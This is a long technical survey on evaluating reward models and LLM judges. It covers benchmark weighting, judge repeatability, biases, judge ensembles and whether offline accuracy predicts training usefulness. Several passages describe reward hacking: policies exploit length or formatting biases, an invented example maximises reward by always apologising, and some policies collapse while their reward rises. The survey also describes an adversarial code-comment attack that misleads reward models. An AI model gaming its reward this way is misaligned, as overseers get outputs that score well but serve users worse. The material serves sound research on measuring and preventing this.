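RewardBench 2 weights its six domains equally, so the three smallest (Ties, Precise Instruction Following and Math) make up half of the score but only 24% of the prompts. For the top-scoring reward model in Malik and colleagues' results, these domains also account for about 91% of the score's sampling variance. That model's average of 84.1 has a 95% interval of roughly ±2.1 points, compared with ±1.4 if every prompt counted equally.

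One more correct answer in Precise Instruction Following raises the overall average by 0.10 points. Three neighbouring judges in the published table average 75.5, 75.4 and 75.3, so different results on two instruction-following prompts could change their order.

The weighting can also reverse much larger gaps. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a plain average of 79.5 and the reward model QRM-Gemma-2-27B has 76.7, but weighting the domains by their number of prompts gives 80.4 for Gemini and 83.0 for QRM-Gemma. Gemini is far better at mathematics and precise instructions, which count for more in the plain average, and QRM-Gemma is better at Safety and Focus, which have more prompts. Neither weighting is neutral, so someone choosing a judge should weight the domains by how often they expect to use each skill and check whether the winner changes under other reasonable weights.

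### Picking a winner from a hundred

Malik and colleagues evaluated more than 100 reward models, and with that many, the highest score is probably partly due to luck. If 100 judges were equally accurate and any two disagreed on 66 of the 1,019 items, as Judges X and Y do, the top scorer would still score about 1.4 points above the average. On new items, its score would probably fall, and a different judge would probably come first.

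Testing many pairs creates the same problem. *Judging the Judges* reports seven McNemar tests without correcting for their number. If none of the tested strategies had an effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be about 30%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* applies the Holm correction, which sorts the *p*-values of $m$ comparisons and requires the smallest to be below $0.05/m$, the next below $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on until one fails. With 100 judges there are 4,950 pairs, so the smallest *p*-value would have to be below about 0.00001.

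A split test is usually more practical. The builder uses half of the prompts to choose a shortlist of perhaps three judges, then compares only those three on the other half. Choosing the shortlist this way doesn't inflate the scores on the second half.

### Does the same judge give the same verdict again?

A trained reward model that outputs a single score gives nearly the same score each time it is run on the same text. A chat model usually samples its reply, so its verdict can change between runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges repeatedly compared the same pairs of responses for 29 questions, and both had an average flip rate of about 14%. The rate varied widely between questions. GPT-4.1-mini's was 56% on one reasoning question, and each judge's was above 20% on eight questions.

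Repeatability varies a great deal between judges and set-ups. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran judges three times on MT-Bench, and the most consistent, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 14 judges and found much higher agreement between runs, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.9 for every judge on MT-Bench. It also swapped the order of the two responses and counted how often the verdict changed. These are four of its results on JudgeBench:

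| Judge | Agreement between runs (alpha) | Verdicts that changed with the order |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.978 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.896 | 38.0% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 14 judges, yet more than a third of its verdicts depended on which response came first. Rerunning it with the responses in the same order would not reveal this, so a builder should run every pair in both orders and report how often the verdicts conflict.

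Zhu points out that repeated runs with one prompt measure only the randomness in sampling, so testing whether verdicts depend on the wording of the instructions requires several wordings. Zhu also warns about reliability statistics that need no gold labels. KR-20, a common measure of internal consistency, mostly reflects the stored answers. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the error-free gold labels, and in simulations, changing the mix of stored answers moved it from 0.01 to 0.68 while the judge's error rate stayed the same.

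If a judge's verdicts vary between runs, averaging its accuracy over several runs gives a more precise estimate. Wang calculates the benefit for two models that each get about half the questions right on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, and the same arithmetic applies to judges. With a single run of each model and an unpaired test, the smallest detectable gap is about 11 points. Either pairing the results by question or averaging over runs lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

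Averaging accuracy over five runs estimates the accuracy of a single run. Taking the majority verdict of the five creates a different judge, which may be more accurate but needs five runs for every verdict. Setting the sampling temperature to zero removes most of the randomness, but Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise, because it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance between items.

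### Stable averages and stable verdicts

A judge's score can stay the same while many of its verdicts change. If Judge X judged the 1,019 items again and changed 140 verdicts, 70 from right to wrong and 70 from wrong to right, it would still score 89.7%.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested 60 judge designs, which combined ten recent reasoning models with different levels of prompt detail and amounts of reasoning. Each design judged whether 600 answers to very hard questions were correct, with the right answer supplied each time. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%, and changing the prompt moved it by only 0.4 points on average. But on the 47 items where the designs disagreed most, changing the prompt switched 17.5% of verdicts and changing the model switched 36.5%. The accuracy figures are somewhat inflated, because whenever at least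 90% of the designs agreed on an item, their majority verdict became its gold label.

The kind of error also changed with the prompt. Wrong answers that the judges passed made up 81.3% of their errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. Two studies with equally accurate judges could report different success rates for the same policy because they worded the judges' instructions differently.

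A stable average is enough to estimate a policy's success rate over a thousand tasks, or to compare two policies if the judge errs in the same way on both. Best-of-N selection, filtering training examples and deciding whether to accept a particular answer all need stable individual verdicts. Reinforcement learning falls between these cases. Random changes in verdicts partly cancel out over many samples, but the policy can learn to exploit a score that depends on formatting or wording.

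### Rewriting the responses

A reward model that always gives identical text the same score may still change its mind when the text is reworded. *reWordBench* tests this with 28 rewrites of items from the original RewardBench. They include paraphrases, typing errors, extra spaces and changes to code that leave its function intact. The correct response should still win after each rewrite. Seven trained reward models and three prompted or fine-tuned language models took the test, with results like these:

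| Rewrite | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | InternLM2-20B reward model | Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% → 91% | 89% → 89% | 93% → 92% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
| Swapped answer formats (mathematics) | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 97% → 83% |
| Misleading comments in code | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 42% |

For the last row, the researchers added the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program and "good" to every line of the wrong one. Few ordinary responses look like this deliberate attack. The paraphrases are more worrying because they resemble ordinary variation, although a language model wrote them and may have changed the meaning of some.

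The mathematics row shows a flaw in the benchmark. In the original items, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box and the wrong one always puts it under a heading. Swapping these formats lowered the smaller Skywork model's accuracy by 22 points and left the InternLM model's unchanged, so a 1-point lead for Skywork became a 22-point lead for InternLM. Across all the rewrites, the trained reward model with the highest original accuracy lost first place in 18 of 28 cases.

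The researchers also trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores by penalizing the squared difference between the scores. Rewriting RewardBench's harder chat items then lowered accuracy by an average of 8.7 points instead of 16.6. Accuracy on the rewritten items rose from 54.1% to 57.7%, but accuracy on the original items fell from 70.6% to 66.4%, so the more robust model would have looked worse on the original test alone.

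### Biases that change the ranking

If a judge favours longer responses, its ranking can depend on how often the correct response is the longer one. Suppose one judge is right on 95% of pairs when the correct response is longer and 75% when it is shorter, while another is right on 86% either way. If the correct response is longer in 70% of pairs, the first judge scores higher, at 89% to 86%. If it is longer in half of them, the first judge scores lower, at 85% to 86%. Separate scores for the two kinds of pair, like those in RM-Bench, show why the ranking changed. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found length bias in three judges but none in a Skywork model.

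Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own responses, is harder to measure because a good model's responses may deserve high scores. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the average scores ten judges gave their own responses and those of other models. Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points higher and GPT-5.5 0.86 points higher, but Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. These raw differences don't separate bias from quality, and the apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors.

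One way to remove the effect of quality is to keep the response fixed and change the judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) does this for medical answers. If $r_k$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives to an answer written by model $j$, and there are $J$ judges, the bias is

$$D_j = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k\neq j} r_k - r_j.$$

If four outside judges rank the answer 2nd, 3rd, 3rd and 4th and its author ranks it 1st, the author's bias is two places. Every judge ranks the same answer, so its quality isn't counted as bias.

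A model also often misjudges answers to questions it gets wrong itself. It may choose its own wrong answer because it can't identify the right one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore also measures how often the judge chooses a similarly wrong answer from another model of comparable ability, and subtracts that rate to estimate self-preference.

A judge may also favor answers from other models in its family, so *Who Judges Matters* (2026) has judges score only other models' responses and adjusts for quality before comparing families. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a possible case in Gemini 3.7 Flash, which judged answers written entirely by another Gemini model. At least 96.6% of its errors were wrong answers that it passed. But they had no answers from other developers' models to compare, so Gemini 3.7 Flash may be lenient with all models. A builder who suspects family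 preference can recompute the ranking without the items that involve a judge's own family.

### Combining judges

If no judge is clearly best, a builder can combine several. Suppose three judges are each right on 80% of pass/fail items and their errors are independent. A majority vote is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3(0.8^2)(0.2) = 0.896.$$

If all three judges fail on the same 10% of items and make independent errors on the rest, each can still be right on 80% overall, but the majority vote is right on only 87%. Adding more judges that fail on those same items could never raise it above 90%. On items where each judge is right less than half the time, voting makes the result worse.

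Agreement between judges can reveal shared errors. If two judges are each right on 80% of items and their errors are independent, they would both be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they agree on 78% instead, both are wrong on 9%, more than twice as many. Errors in the gold labels can produce the same pattern, so the items on which all the judges contradict the label are worth rechecking by hand.

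Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that when models rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences on a numerical scale, averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the average deviation from people's ratings by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity. Averaging also avoids relying on one model. Across twelve combinations of prompt and scale, five different models came first for sentiment and six for toxicity, and GLM-5.3 ranged from first to ninth on toxicity.

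A plain vote gives a poor judge as much influence as a good one. Weaver, a method that first appeared in 2025, estimates how much to trust each. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, used it to choose among 100 answers that Llama 3.3 70B wrote to each question. Their 33 verifiers were open reward models and prompted chat models. The method works as follows:

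1. Put each verifier's scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and convert them into pass/fail votes, using a few labelled questions to set the pass mark.
2. Drop verifiers that pass nearly everything or nearly nothing, unless the share of correct answers makes that plausible.
3. Estimate each remaining verifier's success recall and fail recall from how often pairs of verifiers agree.
4. Use those estimates to calculate the probability that each answer is correct, and return the most probable one.

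The third step replaces most of the labels. If verifiers $i$ and $j$ have success recalls $s_i$ and $s_j$ and fail recalls $f_i$ and $f_j$, and a share $\pi$ of answers is correct, then both should pass an answer with probability

$$\pi s_i s_j + (1-\pi)(1-f_i)(1-f_j).$$

Counting how often two verifiers both pass an answer doesn't require the left-out labels. With 33 verifiers, there are 528 pairs and only 66 unknown recalls, so an optimiser can search for the recalls that best fit all the counts.

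In the fourth step, a pass from a verifier multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by $s/(1-f)$. This factor is 9 for a strong verifier with both recalls at 90%, and 1.5 for a weak one with both at 60%. A fail from the weak verifier divides the odds by 1.5. One pass from the strong verifier therefore outweighs five fails from weak ones, even though the fails would win a majority vote.

| Method of choosing an answer | Average accuracy on four tests |
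|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68.4% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common final answer | 72.2% |
| Single top reward model on RewardBench | 72.7% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice among the 100 answers | 91.9% |

Weaver achieved about 82% of the possible improvement over taking the first answer. Part of this came from using more verifiers than the plain average in the table, and not just from the weighting. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared the two methods on matched sets of verifiers, Weaver beat the plain average by 2.4 to 10.1 points.

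It also needed some labels. In one comparison, accuracy was 79.0% with a fixed pass mark, 84.5% with labels for 1% of the data and 87.5% with labels for 5%. The researchers had also excluded reward models that did no better than chance on the benchmarks' training questions. Some such exclusion is necessary because agreement counts alone can't distinguish a group of verifiers that is usually right from one that is usually wrong.

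The formula's main weakness is that it assumes two verifiers' errors are independent once we know whether the answer is correct. If several verifiers all favor long answers, they will often agree, and Weaver will overestimate their accuracy. Good verifiers' scores should still correlate, because they all depend on whether the answer is correct. Two verifiers that are each 80% accurate with independent errors would have a correlation of 0.36 if half of the answers were correct. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report average correlations of only 0.02 to 0.04 and take this as a sign of diversity, but such low averages suggest that many of the verifiers carried little information. Gains also shrank as more verifiers were added, which the researchers attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

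Running 33 verifiers on 100 answers takes 3,300 scores per question. To reduce the computation, the team trained a single model with about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined score. This model kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and used 99.97% less computation for verification. The team trained it on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the remaining 20%. Because the training and test questions came from the same datasets, the model may do less well on other kinds of question.

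## Checking whether the offline score predicts usefulness

Developers usually pick a reward model from a leaderboard for best-of-N selection or for training a policy. Offline accuracy predicts success at selection fairly well. The evidence that it predicts success at training is weaker, and the outcome of training depends on the policy and on how hard the developer trains it.

### Choosing among finished responses

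Malik and colleagues tested best-of-N selection with 113 reward models whose RewardBench 2 scores ranged widely. One policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks, which covered mathematics, coding, reasoning, factual recall, instruction following and chat. Each reward model picked one of the 16, and the team marked its picks. The average result had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. (Pearson's correlation is 1 when the points on a graph lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear trend.)

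Scores in the Factuality domain best predicted results on the seven benchmarks. Math scores predicted mathematics and coding results especially well. Focus and Ties scores were less predictive, probably because none of the benchmarks tests those skills directly.

A simple model shows why accuracy should work here. Suppose a judge's score is the response's true quality plus a random error, both follow bell curves, and the score has correlation $\rho$ with true quality. Then

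$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi},$$

and picking the top-scoring of N responses achieves a share $\rho$ of the improvement that a perfect judge would achieve. A judge with 70.5% accuracy gets 60% of the possible improvement, one with 79.5% gets 80%, and one with 85.6% gets 90%.

The model fails when errors aren't random, as in Cobbe and colleagues' experiment, where sampling more than 400 solutions made the results worse.

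### Training a policy

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train copies of the same policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm. They averaged each trained policy's results over nine tasks. The starting policy scored 54.1. A published version of it, trained on the same preference data without a separate reward model, scored 60.3.

Reward models with low RewardBench 2 scores tended to produce worse policies. But as scores rose from 49.8 to 68.5, the policies did not clearly improve and performed about as well as the published version. Best-of-N results still correlated with the score.

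Some high-scoring reward models did much worse than this. Results fell sharply when the reward model and the policy started from different models. For example, top-scoring reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct often failed to improve the Tulu policy at all, even though they and the policy descend from the same Llama base model. Results also fell when the reward model had learned from prompts unlike those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a leading reward model and apply it to their own policy's starting model, instead of downloading the leading reward model.

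They reported the best checkpoint (saved version) from each run, across various training settings. This is reasonable for a developer who can evaluate many checkpoints, but it hides any collapse that came after a run improved.

LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes a different training test, which Frick and colleagues ran to check their PPE benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The team used each of nine reward models to select a set of chosen and rejected examples from these responses. They then trained a separate copy of the Llama model on each set by direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons of the nine trained copies and three unaltered models.

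| Reward model | Agreement with votes on hard prompts | Trained policy's Arena score |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| None (the original Llama model) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
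| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 1172 |

Each Arena score has a 95% interval of about 10 points either way, so four of the nine reward models produced policies that were not measurably better than the original. One of the four, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, led RewardBench at the time.

The two columns have a correlation of 0.71. With only nine reward models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.93, so the data are consistent with anything from a very weak to a very strong relationship.

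Of the measures that LMArena compared on the human votes, accuracy predicted the Arena scores best. Measures of how well a reward model ranks whole chatbots had almost no predictive value. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B's ranking of the 20 chatbots in the data had the highest rank correlation with the human ranking (0.95) of the nine reward models, but the model was the least accurate on individual pairs. A small average preference for better chatbots is enough to rank them correctly over thousands of replies, whereas training on pairs requires the individual choices to be right.

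A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted its usefulness better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. LMArena suggests that a policy can exploit any weak domain during training, which may be true, but the policies in this experiment had little opportunity to do so. The original Llama model wrote all the responses before training began, so the reward models never scored anything a changed policy wrote. In this respect the test is closer to best-of-N than to PPO.

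### The same judges in both uses

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) compared selection and training under matched conditions. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. Each reward model was then used as the "gold" standard of true quality, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes, giving 90 pairs.

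For each pair, they measured how often the substitute agreed with the gold standard on RewardBench, and then how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved with the substitute:

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}.$$

Here $J$ is the average gold score, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy optimised for the substitute, and $\pi^*$ is the one optimised for the gold standard. If the average gold score is 2 for $\pi_0$, 5 for $\pi$ and 6 for $\pi^*$, then $\pi$ has achieved three-quarters of the possible improvement.

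Accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with this measure for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO, but substitutes with similar accuracy still led to quite different results. The 90 pairs come from only ten reward models, so they provide less evidence than 90 independent pairs would. Random label flips are also milder than the errors of real reward models, which share systematic biases, such as a preference for length, that a policy can learn to exploit.

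Wen and colleagues then varied the test items to see which best predicted usefulness. For best-of-N, the most useful comparisons were between middling and poor responses. For PPO, they were between very good and middling ones. This makes sense because PPO moves the policy further towards high-scoring responses. Including more responses per prompt also improved the prediction, even with the same annotation budget.

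Replacing RewardBench's original responses with responses from the policy itself raised the rank correlation with PPO results from 0.61 to 0.65, but lowered the correlation with best-of-N results from 0.75 to 0.64. The choice of prompts seems to matter more for training. The rank correlation with PPO results kept falling as Wen and colleagues reworded a larger share of the test prompts.

### Why a narrow range lowers the correlation

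A correlation depends on which judges are compared as well as on the test. If the judges range from terrible to excellent, the differences in quality are large compared with the random scatter in the results. Among ten good judges, the differences are small but the scatter is the same size, so the correlation tends to be weaker.

Suppose the correlation is $r$ in a broad group, and a shortlist has scores that spread only $u$ times as widely. If the underlying relationship and the scatter around it stay the same, the correlation in the shortlist is

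$$r' = \frac{ur}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}.$$

A correlation of 0.87 falls to 0.66 if the spread of scores is half as wide, and to 0.40 if it is a quarter as wide. A study of leading reward models can therefore find a weak correlation even if the benchmark works as well as it did in the broad group.

This is a defence of the benchmark, but it offers little reassurance to someone choosing from the shortlist. With a correlation of 0.40, the score explains only 16% of the variation in results, so the top-scoring candidate could easily be the wrong choice.

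### Responses that the test never held

In PPO, the reward model has to score text that the policy has only just become likely to write. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied how this affects a policy. It used a gold reward model in place of human annotators, trained other reward models on the gold model's preferences, and optimised policies against those. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual pattern of overoptimization, in which the score being optimised nearly always keeps rising, while true quality rises at first and then often falls. Larger reward models and more preference data reduced overoptimization in the 2022 experiments but did not eliminate it.

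*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. An offline test with no apologetic responses would not have revealed this flaw.

It is tempting to think that a low enough average error would prevent such failures. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove otherwise in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. Their result is that low error on the training data doesn't guarantee low regret, where regret is the value lost because the final policy is worse than the best possible one. A small invented example gives the idea:

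| Response | Share of the starting policy's output | True value | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 39.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Apology with no answer | 0.1% | 0 | 2 |

The reward model is exactly right on 99.9% of the policy's output and off by 2 on the rest, so its average error is 0.002. But the policy with the highest reward apologises every time, so the average true value falls from 0.6 to 0.

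If only one response in a million were an apology, the average error would be 0.000002 and the final policy would be just as bad. The average error can fall below any positive limit and the failure can still happen, as long as the mistake is on a rare enough response. A low average error is reassuring only if it is small compared with the share of the rarest response that could do damage. In the table, an average error below 0.001 would rule out this failure, because scoring apologies as highly as correct answers would by itself add 0.001. Language models can produce a vast number of rare responses, so no realistic test can reach the equivalent threshold for all of them.

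Developers commonly limit the problem with a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from its starting behaviour. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy gives response $y$ a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, the policy in the example would answer correctly 91% of the time, up from 60%, and apologise 1% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the same reward model, and therefore the same offline accuracy, it would apologise 97% of the time.

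Training may also stop before the policy finds the flaw. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves, for a simplified kind of policy, that mistakes on sufficiently improbable responses have a negligible effect up to any fixed training time. But the probability threshold in the proof shrinks exponentially as training time increases, so a reward model that is safe for a short run may cause problems in a longer one.

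### Score gaps as well as order

Accuracy records only whether the better response scores higher, but training also depends on how much higher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, examine the variance of a reward model's scores over the responses that a policy is likely to write to a prompt. It can be written as

$$\text{Var}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\right],$$

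where $y$ and $y'$ are two independent responses from the policy to prompt $x$.

On the train question, suppose a policy gives correct answer A half the time and wrong answer D the other half. One reward model scores A 0.1 points above D, and another scores it 1 point above. Both rank the answers correctly, but their reward variances on this policy's answers are 0.0025 and 0.25. This difference matters even if both models use the same overall scale, because the first model's large score gaps may occur only on gibberish that this policy never writes.

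When the reward variance is low, the policy gets almost the same reward whatever it writes, so each update changes it very little. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the average variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is 100 times lower, this minimum time is about 4.6 times longer.

They also prove a result for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible response. A perfectly accurate reward model can train this policy arbitrarily slowly, while one with almost zero pairwise accuracy trains it much faster. A reward model could be this inaccurate and still useful if it scored the best response far above the others and ranked the rest in reverse order. With 1,000 possible responses, it would rank only 0.2% of pairs correctly, all of them involving the best response.

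Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory. In some of them, a reward model with higher variance produced a better policy than the true reward did. The variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that separates one policy's responses well may give another policy's responses nearly identical scores. This could partly explain why Malik and colleagues got poor results with reward models of a different origin, although they didn't test that explanation.

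Score variance is a useful second measurement for judges that are already accurate. If a judge scored worse responses much higher than better ones, the large gaps would train a bad policy quickly. To compare variance, a builder can draw several responses per prompt from the policy, put all the judges' scores on a common scale, and check how widely each judge's scores spread within each prompt.

### Checking the judge's reasons

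Some reward models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and they can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user froze during a presentation, and a reward model compares a comforting reply with a cold, clinical one. The model correctly picks the comforting reply, but only because that reply has a bulleted list. A policy trained on this model's verdicts might learn to write more lists.

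The fidelity score is the share of items on which the judge gets both the verdict and the reason right. Gemini 3 Pro writes a reference explanation for each item, using human reviewers' comments where they exist, and then checks whether the judge's explanation contains the decisive point. On a sample of 53 items, Gemini's checks agreed well with those made by people.

Two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, show why it might be worth checking whether an offline score predicts usefulness. They had nearly the same accuracy on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences (74.7% and 74.1%), and on two other benchmarks. But RRM-32B's fidelity score on HelpSteer3 was 30.6%, while Qwen3-14B's was 44.5%. Lai and colleagues used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on outside benchmarks the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed and the policy trained with Qwen3-14B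 improved.

Across the judges used for training, the policy's average result correlated at 0.947 with the fidelity score on HelpSteer3 and at 0.366 with ordinary accuracy. These figures appear to come from only seven judges, RRM-32B and the six below. The policy's average was 53.9 before training.

| Judge | Accuracy | Fidelity score | Trained policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
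| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

For these six alone, the correlations are 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy, so most of the difference between the two measures comes from one collapsed policy. Detecting a collapse is valuable, and RRM-32B did stand out on fidelity but not on accuracy. However, one case isn't enough to establish how reliably the fidelity score detects collapses.

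The smaller changes in the table are less encouraging. Training the 14B judge on verdicts alone lowered its fidelity score by 4.4 points, yet its policy did slightly better. The same training raised the 8B judge's fidelity score a little, but its policy did slightly worse. These policy differences may be noise. The accuracies also span less than 4 points, which by itself would lower accuracy's correlation. As with the six reward models in the Personalized RewardBench check, there are too few judges to settle which measure is better.

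The judges trained on reasons look like a real improvement, since they produced the best policy at both sizes. But Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations for both their training data and the test, so their fidelity scores may partly reflect how closely they learned to match Gemini's way of explaining a choice.

### Counting only the harmful errors

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (April 2026) changes how a test counts mistakes. Ordinary accuracy treats every wrong ranking as equally bad, but some do no damage in training. Roughly, training makes a policy more likely to write responses that score above its current average and less likely to write those that score below it. If two responses both score below the average, the reward model's error in ranking them hardly matters.

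An error in the reward can even help training. Suppose a policy often writes a mediocre response and very rarely writes an excellent one. An accurate reward first makes the mediocre response more common, because the policy samples it far more often, and progress can then stall. In one simulation, the best response had a reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and everything else had −1. The policy stayed on the mediocre response for a long time. When the mediocre response wrongly received −1 too, the policy moved directly to the best one.

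Harm-aware accuracy uses the first of these ideas. An item counts as correct if every rejected response scores below either the preferred response or the policy's average score on that prompt, whichever is higher:

$$\max_k r(x,y_k^-) < \max\{r(x,y^+),\ \bar V(x)\}.$$

Here $\bar V(x)$ is the average score of responses sampled from the policy. For example, Judge 1 scored the wrong answer D at 2.6 and the correct answer A at 2.1 on the train question. If the policy's own answers average 3.0 under Judge 1, the item counts as correct, because training would make D less common. If they average 1.0, it counts as an error.

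The researchers trained four small language models with 13 reward models each and repeated every run three times. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for true quality. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also usually led to a smaller loss than choosing by ordinary accuracy. But the correlations all stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. The researchers conclude that robust evaluation of reward models remains an open problem.

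They suggest that the results are weak because rankings carry only coarse information about true quality and because benchmarks often don't cover the relevant prompts and responses. Their data give some support for the second reason, since accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the outcome much less well than accuracy on prompts from the training set did.

A judge can also get a harm-aware accuracy near 100% just by giving the policy's own responses very high scores, whatever their quality, because nearly all the stored wrong responses will then score below the average. Builders should therefore report harm-aware accuracy next to ordinary accuracy and investigate any judge for which the two are far apart.

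### The effect of reward-model size

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe choosing a reward model for a full training pipeline at NVIDIA. They built reward models of four sizes from the same family and used them to train a 7-billion-parameter policy.

| Reward model's size | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 92.0 |
| 14 billion | 93.2 |
| 32 billion | 93.6 |
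| 72 billion | 95.2 |

The largest reward model scored highest on the benchmark and also produced the best policy on ArenaHard, a test of chat quality, when the scoring controlled for style. But a 3-point gap on the benchmark was a poor guide to how differently the reward models would behave in training. The policy trained with the smallest one raised its reward by writing longer responses, and its ArenaHard score fell a lot when the test controlled for style. Response lengths were much more stable with the largest reward model, and accuracy on a competition mathematics test was about 3 points higher.

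Wang and colleagues made the small reward model more usable by averaging the loss differently and limiting extreme rewards. In one set-up, these changes moved the best checkpoint before training collapsed from step 350 to step 950. The policy's ArenaHard score rose from 46.6 to 50.8, and its style-controlled score rose from 43.1 to 45.8. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was already stable and the changes made little difference.

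Their results also show that the warning about different starting models doesn't always apply, at least with a large reward model from an earlier generation of the same family. The final policies started from Qwen3 base models and the reward model from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, but RLHF still raised the policies' ArenaHard scores by 18 to 20 points. Wang and colleagues did, however, draw the RLHF prompts from the reward model's training data, because unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or caused it to collapse.

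During RLHF, the 8-billion-parameter policy's score on IFEval, which checks whether responses obey exact instructions, fell from 66.3 to 45.5. Wang and colleagues think the main cause was overlap between the training prompts and the IFEval prompts, but also that the qualities the reward model favoured could conflict with strict rules. The original RewardBench has no section devoted to such rules, so the reward model's score of 95 on it gave no reason to expect the drop. A later training stage with automatic checks raised the IFEval score above 66.3.

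### Accuracy as a first screen

Offline accuracy has some use for choosing a training reward, despite the plateau in PPO results, the weak correlations and the collapsed policies. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, the reward models at the bottom of the range produced worse policies, and Wang and colleagues report that low RewardBench scores typically led to poor results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues call accuracy a prerequisite for good training but not sufficient, which seems a fair reading of the evidence.

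Razin and colleagues' useful but inaccurate reward model is a less serious exception than it seems, because it ranks the best response first. It would pass a test of choosing the best of four responses whenever the four included that response. This example is a better argument against relying on pairwise accuracy alone than against testing accuracy at all.

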